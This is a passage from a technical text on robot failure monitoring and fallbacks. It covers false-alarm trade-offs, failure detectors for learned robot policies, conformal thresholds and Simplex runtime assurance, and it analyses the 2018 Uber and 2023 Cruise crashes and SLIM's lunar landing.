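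There is less evidence about how well the monitor detects real failures. The winch and electromagnet weren't ready, so the team's tests on the real helicopter covered only the conditions for flight, and the helicopter rarely did anything wrong. Most tests used simulated failures, such as a dropped box. Some of these failures were unintentional, because simulated boxes sometimes bounced or rolled away after the helicopter released them. The planner could then get the box's new position from the simulator, whereas a real helicopter would have to search for it.

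### False alarms and delay on the cart

Suppose the warehouse cart's plan assumes a clear aisle, and a monitor applies the brakes when the range finder shows an obstacle within 1.8 m. Stray reflections cause a false alarm in 1% of readings. At 10 readings a second, or 36,000 an hour, the cart would brake unnecessarily about 360 times an hour.

The engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarming readings in a row. If each reading has a 1% chance of being a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance that a given three consecutive readings are all false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million.

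| Alarming readings needed in a row | False alarms per hour | Added delay | Added travel at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | none | none |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |

If the alarm requires three readings in a row, the cart would have a false alarm about once every 28 hours. But the extra 0.4 m uses up its entire braking margin, even before counting the distance it travels between readings. The delay can also be longer, because the count starts again whenever a reading misses the obstacle. If the range finder detects a real obstacle in only 90% of readings, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the first three misses it.

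In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters. A sheet of shiny plastic wrap, for example, may reflect the laser for several readings as the cart drives past. Suppose 1% of readings are still false alarms, but each one has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false readings an hour form about 180 clusters, a quarter of which last at least three readings. The cart therefore brakes unnecessarily about 45 times an hour, more than a thousand times the rate calculated for independent errors.

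The engineer would have to require 13 alarming readings in a row to get back to about 0.04 false alarms an hour. That adds 1.2 seconds, in which the cart travels 2.4 m and hits the obstacle. Engineers therefore need to measure how long false alarms last, as well as how often they occur, before choosing the number of readings.

A second kind of sensor can help more than a longer wait. If a sonar also gives false alarms 1% of the time, independently of the laser, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to 3.6 an hour without adding delay. However, the cart then misses any obstacle that one of the sensors can't detect.

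### What monitors miss in long deployments

Bohne and Kisliuk, in *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, distinguish between problems a robot solves, problems it recognises and reports to a person, and problems it never recognises. They built a monitoring system for a farm robot and tested it in ten simulated five-hour runs. They injected an average of about 14 problems per run, including sensor failures, lost connections and failed docking.

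The system responded as expected in 95.89% of cases. It raised some false alarms about the robot's position, and twice it missed a growing difference between the distances measured by wheel odometry and satellite navigation. Two runs ended early because the robot couldn't dock with its charger, though the monitor had detected the problem.

This result is probably close to a best case. The researchers injected only the types of problem they designed the monitors to detect, so the test didn't measure how the system handles others. All ten runs also used the same random seed to select the problems, so they covered less variety than ten independent runs would.

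Robots in real deployments run into problems that nobody anticipated. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged inspection robot that operated for 49 days at a test facility and 35 days at the JET fusion reactor in England. During the 49 days, people had to intervene 25 times, and the interventions that were more than minor were about 78 hours apart. Someone had to correct the robot's estimate of its position three times.

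The robot finds its position by matching laser scans to a stored map, starting from its previous estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, the matching may not correct it. The robot's software monitored the battery and could plan a new route around a blocked path, but neither function would reveal a wrong position. One fault in the localisation software appeared only after heat had slowed the robot's computer. Monitoring the processing delay might have given some warning, but only if someone had thought to do so beforehand.

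*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory soldering robot that worked on 108 motors without a dedicated anomaly detection system. The team then added one for eight types of problem, such as a failed lamp above the worktable or a cable tip too large for its hole. The eight include the problems that had occurred in the factory. The team measured detection rates in later stress tests, so the rates apply only to known problems. A person still inspects the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes and can catch defects that the monitors don't cover.

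Adding monitors also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Doherty and colleagues warn that a persistent false alarm can be worse than missing a minor failure, because it can stop the robot from doing anything. Suppose the sensor that detects a box on the cart is stuck at "empty". The cart loads the box, but the monitor detects no box on the cart or the shelf. No kernel holds, and the planner can't find a way to deliver a box that seems to be missing, so the cart stays where it is with the box on board. Requiring three readings in a row wouldn't help, because every reading is wrong.

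Bohne and Kisliuk list "sustained recovery" among the problems to monitor. It occurs when a robot starts to deal with a problem but never returns to normal operation.

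## Detecting failure when a learned policy replaces the plan

The warehouse cart's plan listed what had to be true before each step, so a monitor could check those conditions. A learned policy returns only a short sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk and then runs the policy again. The chunk includes no such conditions, for example that the gripper should by now be holding a cup, so a monitor has to use other signals to tell whether the run is going wrong.

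Learned policies still fail often on hard tasks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of runs and the robot policy π0.5 in 6.91%.

Engineers can't easily list the possible failures in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy for putting a square on a peg that failed in several ways. It sometimes failed to pick up the square, sometimes dropped it too early or too late, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. Many monitors therefore learn only from successful runs and look for departures from them.

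### Unfamiliar inputs

A policy tends to be less reliable when its inputs differ from its training data. Pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor measure of this difference, so monitors usually compare *features*, the numbers a neural network computes from an image. One common measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*, extends the Kalman filter's gate to many quantities. For a single feature, the squared distance is the squared difference from the training average divided by the variance.

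*Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. Engineers leave the first with random settings and train the second to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The second network copies well on similar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a score of how unfamiliar an input is. Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, can use this score or several others. The most consistent score comes from a network that turns familiar inputs into values resembling standard random noise. If the values are unusually large, the input is probably unfamiliar.

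An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a failure. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a policy for closing a box still succeeded in 41% of runs after the researchers changed the box's size. A detector based on the policy's image features flagged every run with the resized box, including the successes. With ordinary boxes, the same detector flagged only 2% of successes but missed three quarters of the failures, so it was mostly detecting the change in the box.

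One remedy is to check each anomaly a second time. The monitor in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first detects unusual observations, then uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to discard those that don't threaten the task.

### Uncertain and erratic actions

Many policies can produce different actions from the same input, so a monitor can sample several action chunks and measure how much they disagree. Variance is a poor measure of this because it is large when half the samples steer a robot left around an obstacle and half steer it right, even though both routes are fine. *Entropy*, which measures how widely the samples are scattered over the possible actions, stays fairly low when the samples form two tight groups and rises when they spread out.

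In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine this entropy with random network distillation in a monitor called FIPER. It adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. An unfamiliar scene that the policy handles confidently therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, nor does brief uncertainty in a familiar scene.

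Another sign of failure is a policy that keeps changing course. Successive action chunks overlap because the robot runs the policy again before it has finished the previous chunk. STAC samples many chunks at each step and compares the overlapping parts. In the box-closing tests, it detected 99% of the failures in which the robot moved erratically. However, Xu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds per step to run it with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

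Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare only the chunks the policy has already produced. They divide the disagreement by the robot's speed, since a mismatch of 1 cm matters more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. They also smooth the score heavily, because a policy may reasonably change course once. Their monitor raises an alarm if either this score or the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's features is too high. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each run of the policy.

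### The policy's internal activations

A policy's internal activations may also reflect how well the task is going. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the activations of the policy π0-FAST moved into a similar region during failed runs of different tasks. In one run, they entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE trains a small network to turn such activations into a failure score. Unlike FAIL-Detect and FIPER, it needs examples of failed runs as well as successful ones, but it can work on tasks for which nobody has collected runs. It takes less than a millisecond per step.

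A person labels each training run only as a success or a failure, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by comparing the worst moment of each failed run with the worst moment of a successful one. Their training also raises failure scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run and lowers them before it, so the network learns roughly when the failure began.

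### Judging progress from images

A vision-language model can compare what the cameras show with the instruction. This could reveal failures in which the policy still acts smoothly, such as delivering the wrong object. But a single image is often not enough. In the box-closing tests, models that saw only one image recognised at most 7% of the successes.

Park and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-VL the video up to each moment. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for their own monitor, a smaller network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-VL took 2.3 seconds per step, and the monitor took 0.001 seconds. The comparison may slightly understate Qwen3-VL's ability, because a single false alarm marked the whole run as a failure.

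*RoboMonitor* adapts a vision-language model for monitoring. The model first learns from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings by predicting features of later images. It then trains on a much smaller set of runs in which people have labelled each phase, such as "pick" or "place", and any failure. The phase labels provide part of the information that a written plan would have supplied. While the robot works, the monitor needs only the instruction and the camera images, so engineers can use it with different policies.

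In the reel-packing trial described earlier, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 59% to 96%.

RoboMonitor detected failures less well in a harder test on 66 recorded runs. Trained on 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93% of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 46%. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as the threshold changes. It rose to 72% with 100 labelled runs, so labelling more runs may help more than changing the model. RoboMonitor also assigns one phase to the whole robot, which doesn't work when two arms are doing different things.

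### Setting a threshold from successful runs

All these scores need a threshold, but a raw value, such as a feature distance of 4, has no obvious meaning. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from successful runs without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose an engineer records nine successful runs of a robot arm and notes the highest score in each:

2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2.

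To allow false alarms in at most a share α of successful runs, the engineer sorts the *n* peak scores and takes the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

For α = 10%, *k* is 9 and the threshold is 4.2. For α = 20%, *k* is 8 and the threshold is 3.7.

If a tenth successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the highest and exceeding the 4.2 threshold. A stricter limit on false alarms needs more runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for a 5% limit, which again puts the threshold at the highest peak. A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful runs, and Römer and colleagues had 10 for each of their real-robot tasks.

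FAIL-Detect and SAFE let the threshold change during the run, so it can be higher during a difficult grasp than during a simple reach. The guarantee still covers the whole run. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their runs take much longer than others, and the same time step may fall in different parts of the task from one run to another.

### What the guarantee covers

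The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs. It doesn't ensure that the monitor detects any failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

A monitor that meets a 5% limit on flagging successful runs can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor detects 80% of the failures and flags 5% of the successes. It raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

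The limit is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected, and any one set may contain unusually low scores. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% about one time in seven (0.9¹⁹). The engineer can check the rate by running the monitor on more successful runs.

Combining scores also changes the limit on false alarms. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so its false-alarm rate can't be higher than that of either score alone. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, so if each threshold allows false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the combination could flag up to 10% of them.

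Above all, the guarantee requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. In simulation, FAIL-Detect still worked well after Xu and colleagues moved a camera by 10 cm. On real robots, most of its scores flagged most runs as failures, including many that succeeded, after changes such as a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms were perhaps justified. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs first. SAFE sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and uses them on new ones, where the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

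### How recent monitors compare

| Monitor | Signal | Tests | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Mainly unfamiliar inputs | 4 simulated and 2 real tasks | Best balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain actions | 3 simulated and 2 real tasks | 91% of failures detected, 35% of successes flagged | After 30% of the maximum run time |
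| *SAFE* | Activations, learned from successes and failures | New tasks in the simulated LIBERO-10 set | Balanced accuracy 78% with OpenVLA, 80% with π0 | Under 1 ms per step |
| Hide-and-Seek (Park and colleagues) | Activations, learned from successes and failures | Same as SAFE | Balanced accuracy 83% with OpenVLA, 89% with π0 | Near the start of the failure |
| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | Unfamiliar activations or inconsistent actions | 6 real tasks, 2 policies | Area under the precision–recall curve 0.63 to 1.00 | Adds 1–3 ms per policy run |
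| *RoboMonitor* | Cameras and instruction | 40 real reel-packing runs | 15 of 18 failures detected, no false recoveries | 180–200 ms per check |

These results come from different tasks and policies, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors. Some of the results are also optimistic. FAIL-Detect's accuracy is an average of the best score in each setting, which an engineer would know only afterwards. Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window length and threshold type based on how well they worked across the test tasks.

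FIPER's headline result also uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. That threshold limits false alarms at each moment separately, so a long run has many chances to exceed it. With a threshold the guarantee does cover, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs instead of 35%, but detected only 72% of failures. Even 16% is above the limits of 1% to 10% the researchers had set. The tests included altered scenes, to which the guarantee doesn't apply, and the researchers used the same runs for training and calibration.

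Park and colleagues compared several methods more directly by running them on the same tasks. With the policy OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of detection based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, which is close to guessing. FAIL-Detect's main score fell from 66% to 55%, and SAFE's from 82% to 78%. Park and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and they tested only the entropy half of FIPER. But the large drop for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs is plausible, because all inputs from a new task are somewhat unfamiliar.

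How well a monitor detects failures can depend as much on the choice of policy as on the choice of monitor. On LIBERO-Plus, the altered household tasks described earlier, STAC's area under the precision–recall curve was 1.00 with one policy and 0.45 with another. This measure tends to be higher when failures are common, which may explain part of the gap. Engineers should still test a monitor with the policy they intend to use.

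Reported warning times can also be misleading. If a monitor raises a false alarm early in a run that later fails for another reason, most studies count the alarm as an early detection. The surgical-robot study avoids this by having people mark when each failure began and reporting earlier alarms separately.

### Indecision in drone flights

A monitor can also look for erratic behaviour without access to the policy. MazraehKhatiri studied whether visible indecision preceded unsafe flight in simulated drones. The drones used PX4's obstacle-avoidance module, which isn't a learned policy, but the same kind of monitor could work with a learned policy because it needs only the commands.

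Three people examined the paths of 731 flights in two sets and labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a risky path. Separately, they labelled a flight uncertain if the drone hesitated or moved erratically. Of the unsafe flights, 64% in the first set and 89% in the second were also uncertain. But 50% of the uncertain flights in the first set and 26% in the second were safe.

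The monitor, Superialist, tracks the drone's heading commands. The drone has one forward-facing camera and has to turn to look for a way through, so when it can't settle on a route, it turns rapidly back and forth. This turning is easier to see in the commands than in the flight path, which the drone's inertia smooths out.

The monitor uses a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct five-second stretches of heading commands from flights far from obstacles. The network reconstructs unusual patterns badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the average error over four overlapping stretches is too large.

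Superialist detected 13 of 25 unsafe flights in the first set and 120 of 138 in the second, while flagging about 10% of safe flights in both. When it correctly predicted an unsafe flight, its first warning came on average 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle in the first set, and 42 seconds before in the second. The drone was still about 3.5 m from the obstacle at the first warning, so it evidently spent much of the remaining time hesitating nearby. A drone that flew towards a wall without hesitating would not trigger such a warning.

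A search program created the tests to be difficult, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary flights. The 731 flights came from only 74 different tests, each repeated nine or ten times, and provide less evidence than 731 independent flights would. Because the same people judged safety and indecision from the same plots, one judgement may have influenced the other.

### Confident failures and shared errors

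A policy can fail without showing any of the signs these monitors detect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. In these cases, the scene is familiar and successive action chunks agree. A monitor that only compared action chunks might also have missed the failure of the policy that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing.

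A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the policy. FIPER uses the policy's own image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. Römer and colleagues have good reason to use it, since unusual features are more relevant to the policy's behaviour than unusual pixels, and the monitor can learn from only a few runs. But if the encoder produces the same features for an empty gripper and one holding a clear plastic cup, neither the policy nor the monitor can tell them apart. SAFE has the same weakness because it uses the policy's activations.

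RoboMonitor doesn't use the policy's features, but it learned partly from recordings that engineers collected while developing policies. If those recordings contain no transparent cups, both RoboMonitor and the policy may misjudge them. RoboMonitor also relies on cameras. If the policy uses the same cameras and they freeze on an image of a successful grasp, both networks receive the same outdated image.

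Suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs and a monitor misses 10% of failures. If the misses are independent of the cause, 1% of runs fail without an alarm. But if half the failures come from a camera problem that also makes the monitor miss all of them, the figure rises to 5.5%. Even if the monitor caught every other failure, 5% of runs would still fail without an alarm.

A sensor that the policy doesn't use can help more. For example, if the gripper's fingers close completely, they can't be holding a cup, whatever the cameras show. This check needs no training data, but an engineer has to specify when the robot should be holding something, which restores a small part of the plan that the policy replaced.

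## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm only helps if the robot then does something safer. A *fallback* is the simpler or safer behaviour that a robot switches to after an alarm, and a badly chosen one can do more harm than the original error.

### Possible responses

| Response | Example on the warehouse cart | What it needs to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one reading | Use the predicted distance for 0.1 s | A prediction that stays accurate until the next good reading |
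| Slow down | Drop from 2 m/s to 1 m/s | Room to slow, and nothing close behind |
| Change sensor | Use the sonar instead of the laser | A second sensor without the same error |
| Retry | Try again to lift the box | A first attempt that did no damage, and a limit on attempts |
| Replan | Take another aisle | A correct estimate of where the cart is now |
| Stop | Brake and wait | Enough distance, and a place where a stationary cart endangers nobody |
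| Ask a person | Call a remote operator | A cart that stays safe until the person has understood and answered |

Slowing down lets a robot tolerate much larger range errors. A cart that brakes at a reading of 1.8 m can tolerate an error of 0.2 m at 2 m/s, but 1.25 m at 1 m/s. Replanning helps much less with sensor errors, because a cart that is wrong about its position will plan a sensible route from the wrong place. Wertheim and Brafman note that planners of this kind don't weigh the possible outcomes of an action against each other.

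Many robots choose their response based on how much still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company, used five levels of response, listed in an investigation report it released (Cruise, 2024). At the first level, a car with a minor defect finished its shift. At the second, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it braked quickly in its lane.

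A flying helicopter can't stop and wait, so it has to switch from a failed part to a backup in flight. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) describes a design, inherited from Ingenuity, with two flight computers that run in parallel, one of which is in command. If that one fails, the other takes over within a few control cycles, starting from a stored record of the flight mode and the state estimate. This works well if a computer has failed, but if the estimate was wrong, the second computer starts with the same error.

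### The Simplex arrangement

*Runtime assurance* means checking a controller's commands while the robot is working and overriding any that would make it unsafe. In its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller does the job, a simple controller that engineers have verified can keep the robot safe, and a decision module chooses between them. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller, which may be a learned policy, proposes a command.
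2. The decision module works out where that command could take the robot before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the robot carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the robot has settled into a safe state.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the robot is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the robot within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall. The car still meets the requirement not to crash because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller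 can prevent a crash.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. The cart's simple controller could just brake. Engineers then have to verify the brakes and the switch, but not the neural network that steers, and they can retrain the network without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the complex controller.

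According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee also requires the decision module and the simple controller to run in every control cycle. If they share a processor with a large neural network, the network could delay them when they are needed.

### When the cart must switch

For a braking robot, the switching condition is a distance. If *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration, *t* the brake delay, Δ*t* the time between checks and *e* the largest amount by which the obstacle could be closer than estimated, the simple controller must take over when the estimated distance falls to

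*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + *v* × *t* + *v* × Δ*t* + *e*.

At 2 m/s, the first two terms add up to the cart's usual stopping distance of 1.4 m, and the 0.1 seconds until the next check add 0.2 m, so with a perfect sensor the cart must switch at 1.6 m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the engineer allows for three standard deviations, the distance rises to 1.9 m. Allowing for a possible bias of 0.5 m as well raises it to 2.4 m.

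Under that rule, a cart that has to get within 1.5 m of a shelf can't do so at 2 m/s. It can at 0.5 m/s, because the switching distance is then only about 1 m with the same sensor errors. Moving slowly often lets a robot finish its task even when its sensor data is uncertain.

The allowance *e* can also grow during a drive. Suppose the range finder fails 10 m from the pallet, and the cart continues on wheel odometry that may underestimate the distance travelled by 5%. When the odometry reads 8 m, the cart may have travelled 8.4 m, which leaves 1.6 m. It must therefore brake when its estimate of the remaining distance is 2.0 m.

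Few robots are simple enough for such a formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the alternatives into conditions worked out in advance, stored sets of safe states, and checks made while the robot is moving. Stored conditions are quick to look up but tend to be cautious, so they interrupt the complex controller more often than necessary.

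*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) takes the third approach. The software builds a path that follows the plan until a chosen switching time, then follows a backup path to a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that such checks can replace verification of the simple controller. The robot keeps a sequence of commands that has already passed the check, and uses it if a new sequence fails or the check takes too long. Both controllers can then be neural networks that sometimes make mistakes.

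### Standards and flight trials

Testing can't establish the reliability that commercial aviation requires. Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem because engineers can analyse the small verified part mathematically. The standards body ASTM International has a standard practice, F3269, for using runtime assurance on aircraft with complex functions, which it revised in 2021.

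The SAE J3016 standard, which defines the terms for driving automation, has a looser concept for road vehicles. A car should reach a *minimal risk condition* after a failure. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal, and J3016 isn't presented as a safety standard.

Runtime assurance has already saved lives in fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service for less than two years, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

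That system takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Their software continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state and calculates how close the manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit on altitude, g-force or position. As that margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

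In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break one. If we treat the tests as independent, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The tests used bad commands, so they provide little evidence about how the system handles bad sensor data.

A robot can stay within all its safety limits and still do the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into a simulated car's high-level commands, such as its target lane and speed. Safety checks on the car's movements weren't enough to keep it on its mission. A Simplex cart given the wrong destination would likewise drive there without hitting anything.

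### How responses fail

The switching formula uses the estimated distance, so if the range finder has a 0.5 m bias that the engineer left out of *e*, the robot switches to the simple controller 0.5 m too late, however carefully the brakes were verified. Schiaparelli had this problem when it fell back on its radar but kept using the wrong orientation to interpret the readings. A fallback should therefore use its own sensor where possible.

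Requiring three alarming readings in a row reduces false alarms, but the delay adds 0.4 m to the cart's travel, as calculated earlier. This is safe if the engineer adds 0.4 m to the switching distance, but not if someone later changes the alarm rule without adjusting the distance.

A robot can also switch back and forth between controllers. Suppose two range finders take turns and one reads 0.5 m too long. For half a metre of travel, only one sensor's readings trigger braking. If each new reading cancels the last command before the brakes engage, which takes 0.2 seconds, the cart doesn't slow down at all over that distance. Switching can make a robot unstable even when both controllers are stable on their own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this by keeping the simple controller in control for a minimum *dwell time*.

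People are often too slow to serve as the fallback. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, cites research showing that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The cart would travel 4 to 6 m in that time. A remote operator also needs time to connect and work out what is going on, so it makes sense to ask the operator which aisle to take after the cart has stopped, but not whether to brake.

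Stopping can be dangerous too. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise's cars both for braking too hard and for getting stuck in traffic, and says either can increase the risk of a crash. A 2022 recall report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 1997*, describes a safety feature that could brake hard in the middle of a left turn across oncoming traffic. A car that stops there blocks drivers who expected it to clear the lane.

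### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
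| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

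The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. A simpler program that predicted her path from her movement alone might have done better.

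At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency and then, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber called this *action suppression* and had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

When the second was up, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The software was set to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then it was too late for that. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

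Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time under the software's braking limits. Going by the speeds the NTSB lists, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when action suppression began. It needed about 27 m to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, even if the brakes had taken full effect at once. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact. Because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, the car would really have had to start about 2 seconds before impact, when the software still expected a bicycle to stay in the next lane.

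Braking without the one-second delay could still have made the crash less severe. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have fallen only to between 30 and 35 mph.

Uber relied on the operator for everything the software couldn't handle. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its cars, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic braking, but this was off during self-driving tests because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's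 *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

### The 2023 Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

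Exponent traced this second movement to the software misclassifying the collision. The software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the positions of objects just before impact. At that moment the relevant lidars detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. It therefore commanded the car to pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

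The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The fallback depended on two pieces of wrong information, and the car did not have to confirm either before moving.

A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. A much simpler monitor stopped the car after detecting that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

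Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after hitting what might be a person, a car should wait for remote staff, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He suspects that Cruise's choice to have the car pull over had to do with public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. Waiting can block traffic, and a car on a railway crossing may have to move. But Koopman's rule seems a much better default than pulling over, because a short traffic jam does far less harm than driving over someone again.

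Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars because, according to NHTSA, it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

### SLIM's landing on one engine

Japan's SLIM lander had a fallback that worked without the failed part. On 20 January 2024, it was hovering about 50 m above the Moon when the thrust of its two main engines suddenly dropped to about 55%. Sakai (2024), in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing*, reports that one engine had probably lost its nozzle, which a camera image appears to show falling away.

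The remaining engine could only just balance the lander's weight, so SLIM sank at 2 to 3 metres per second. It also drifted sideways, because each engine had been cancelling the other's sideways push. At the end of the hover, the software detected the abnormality and switched modes. It kept the engine firing, tilted the lander to reduce the drift and continued the landing sequence, including the release of two small probes at about 5 metres.

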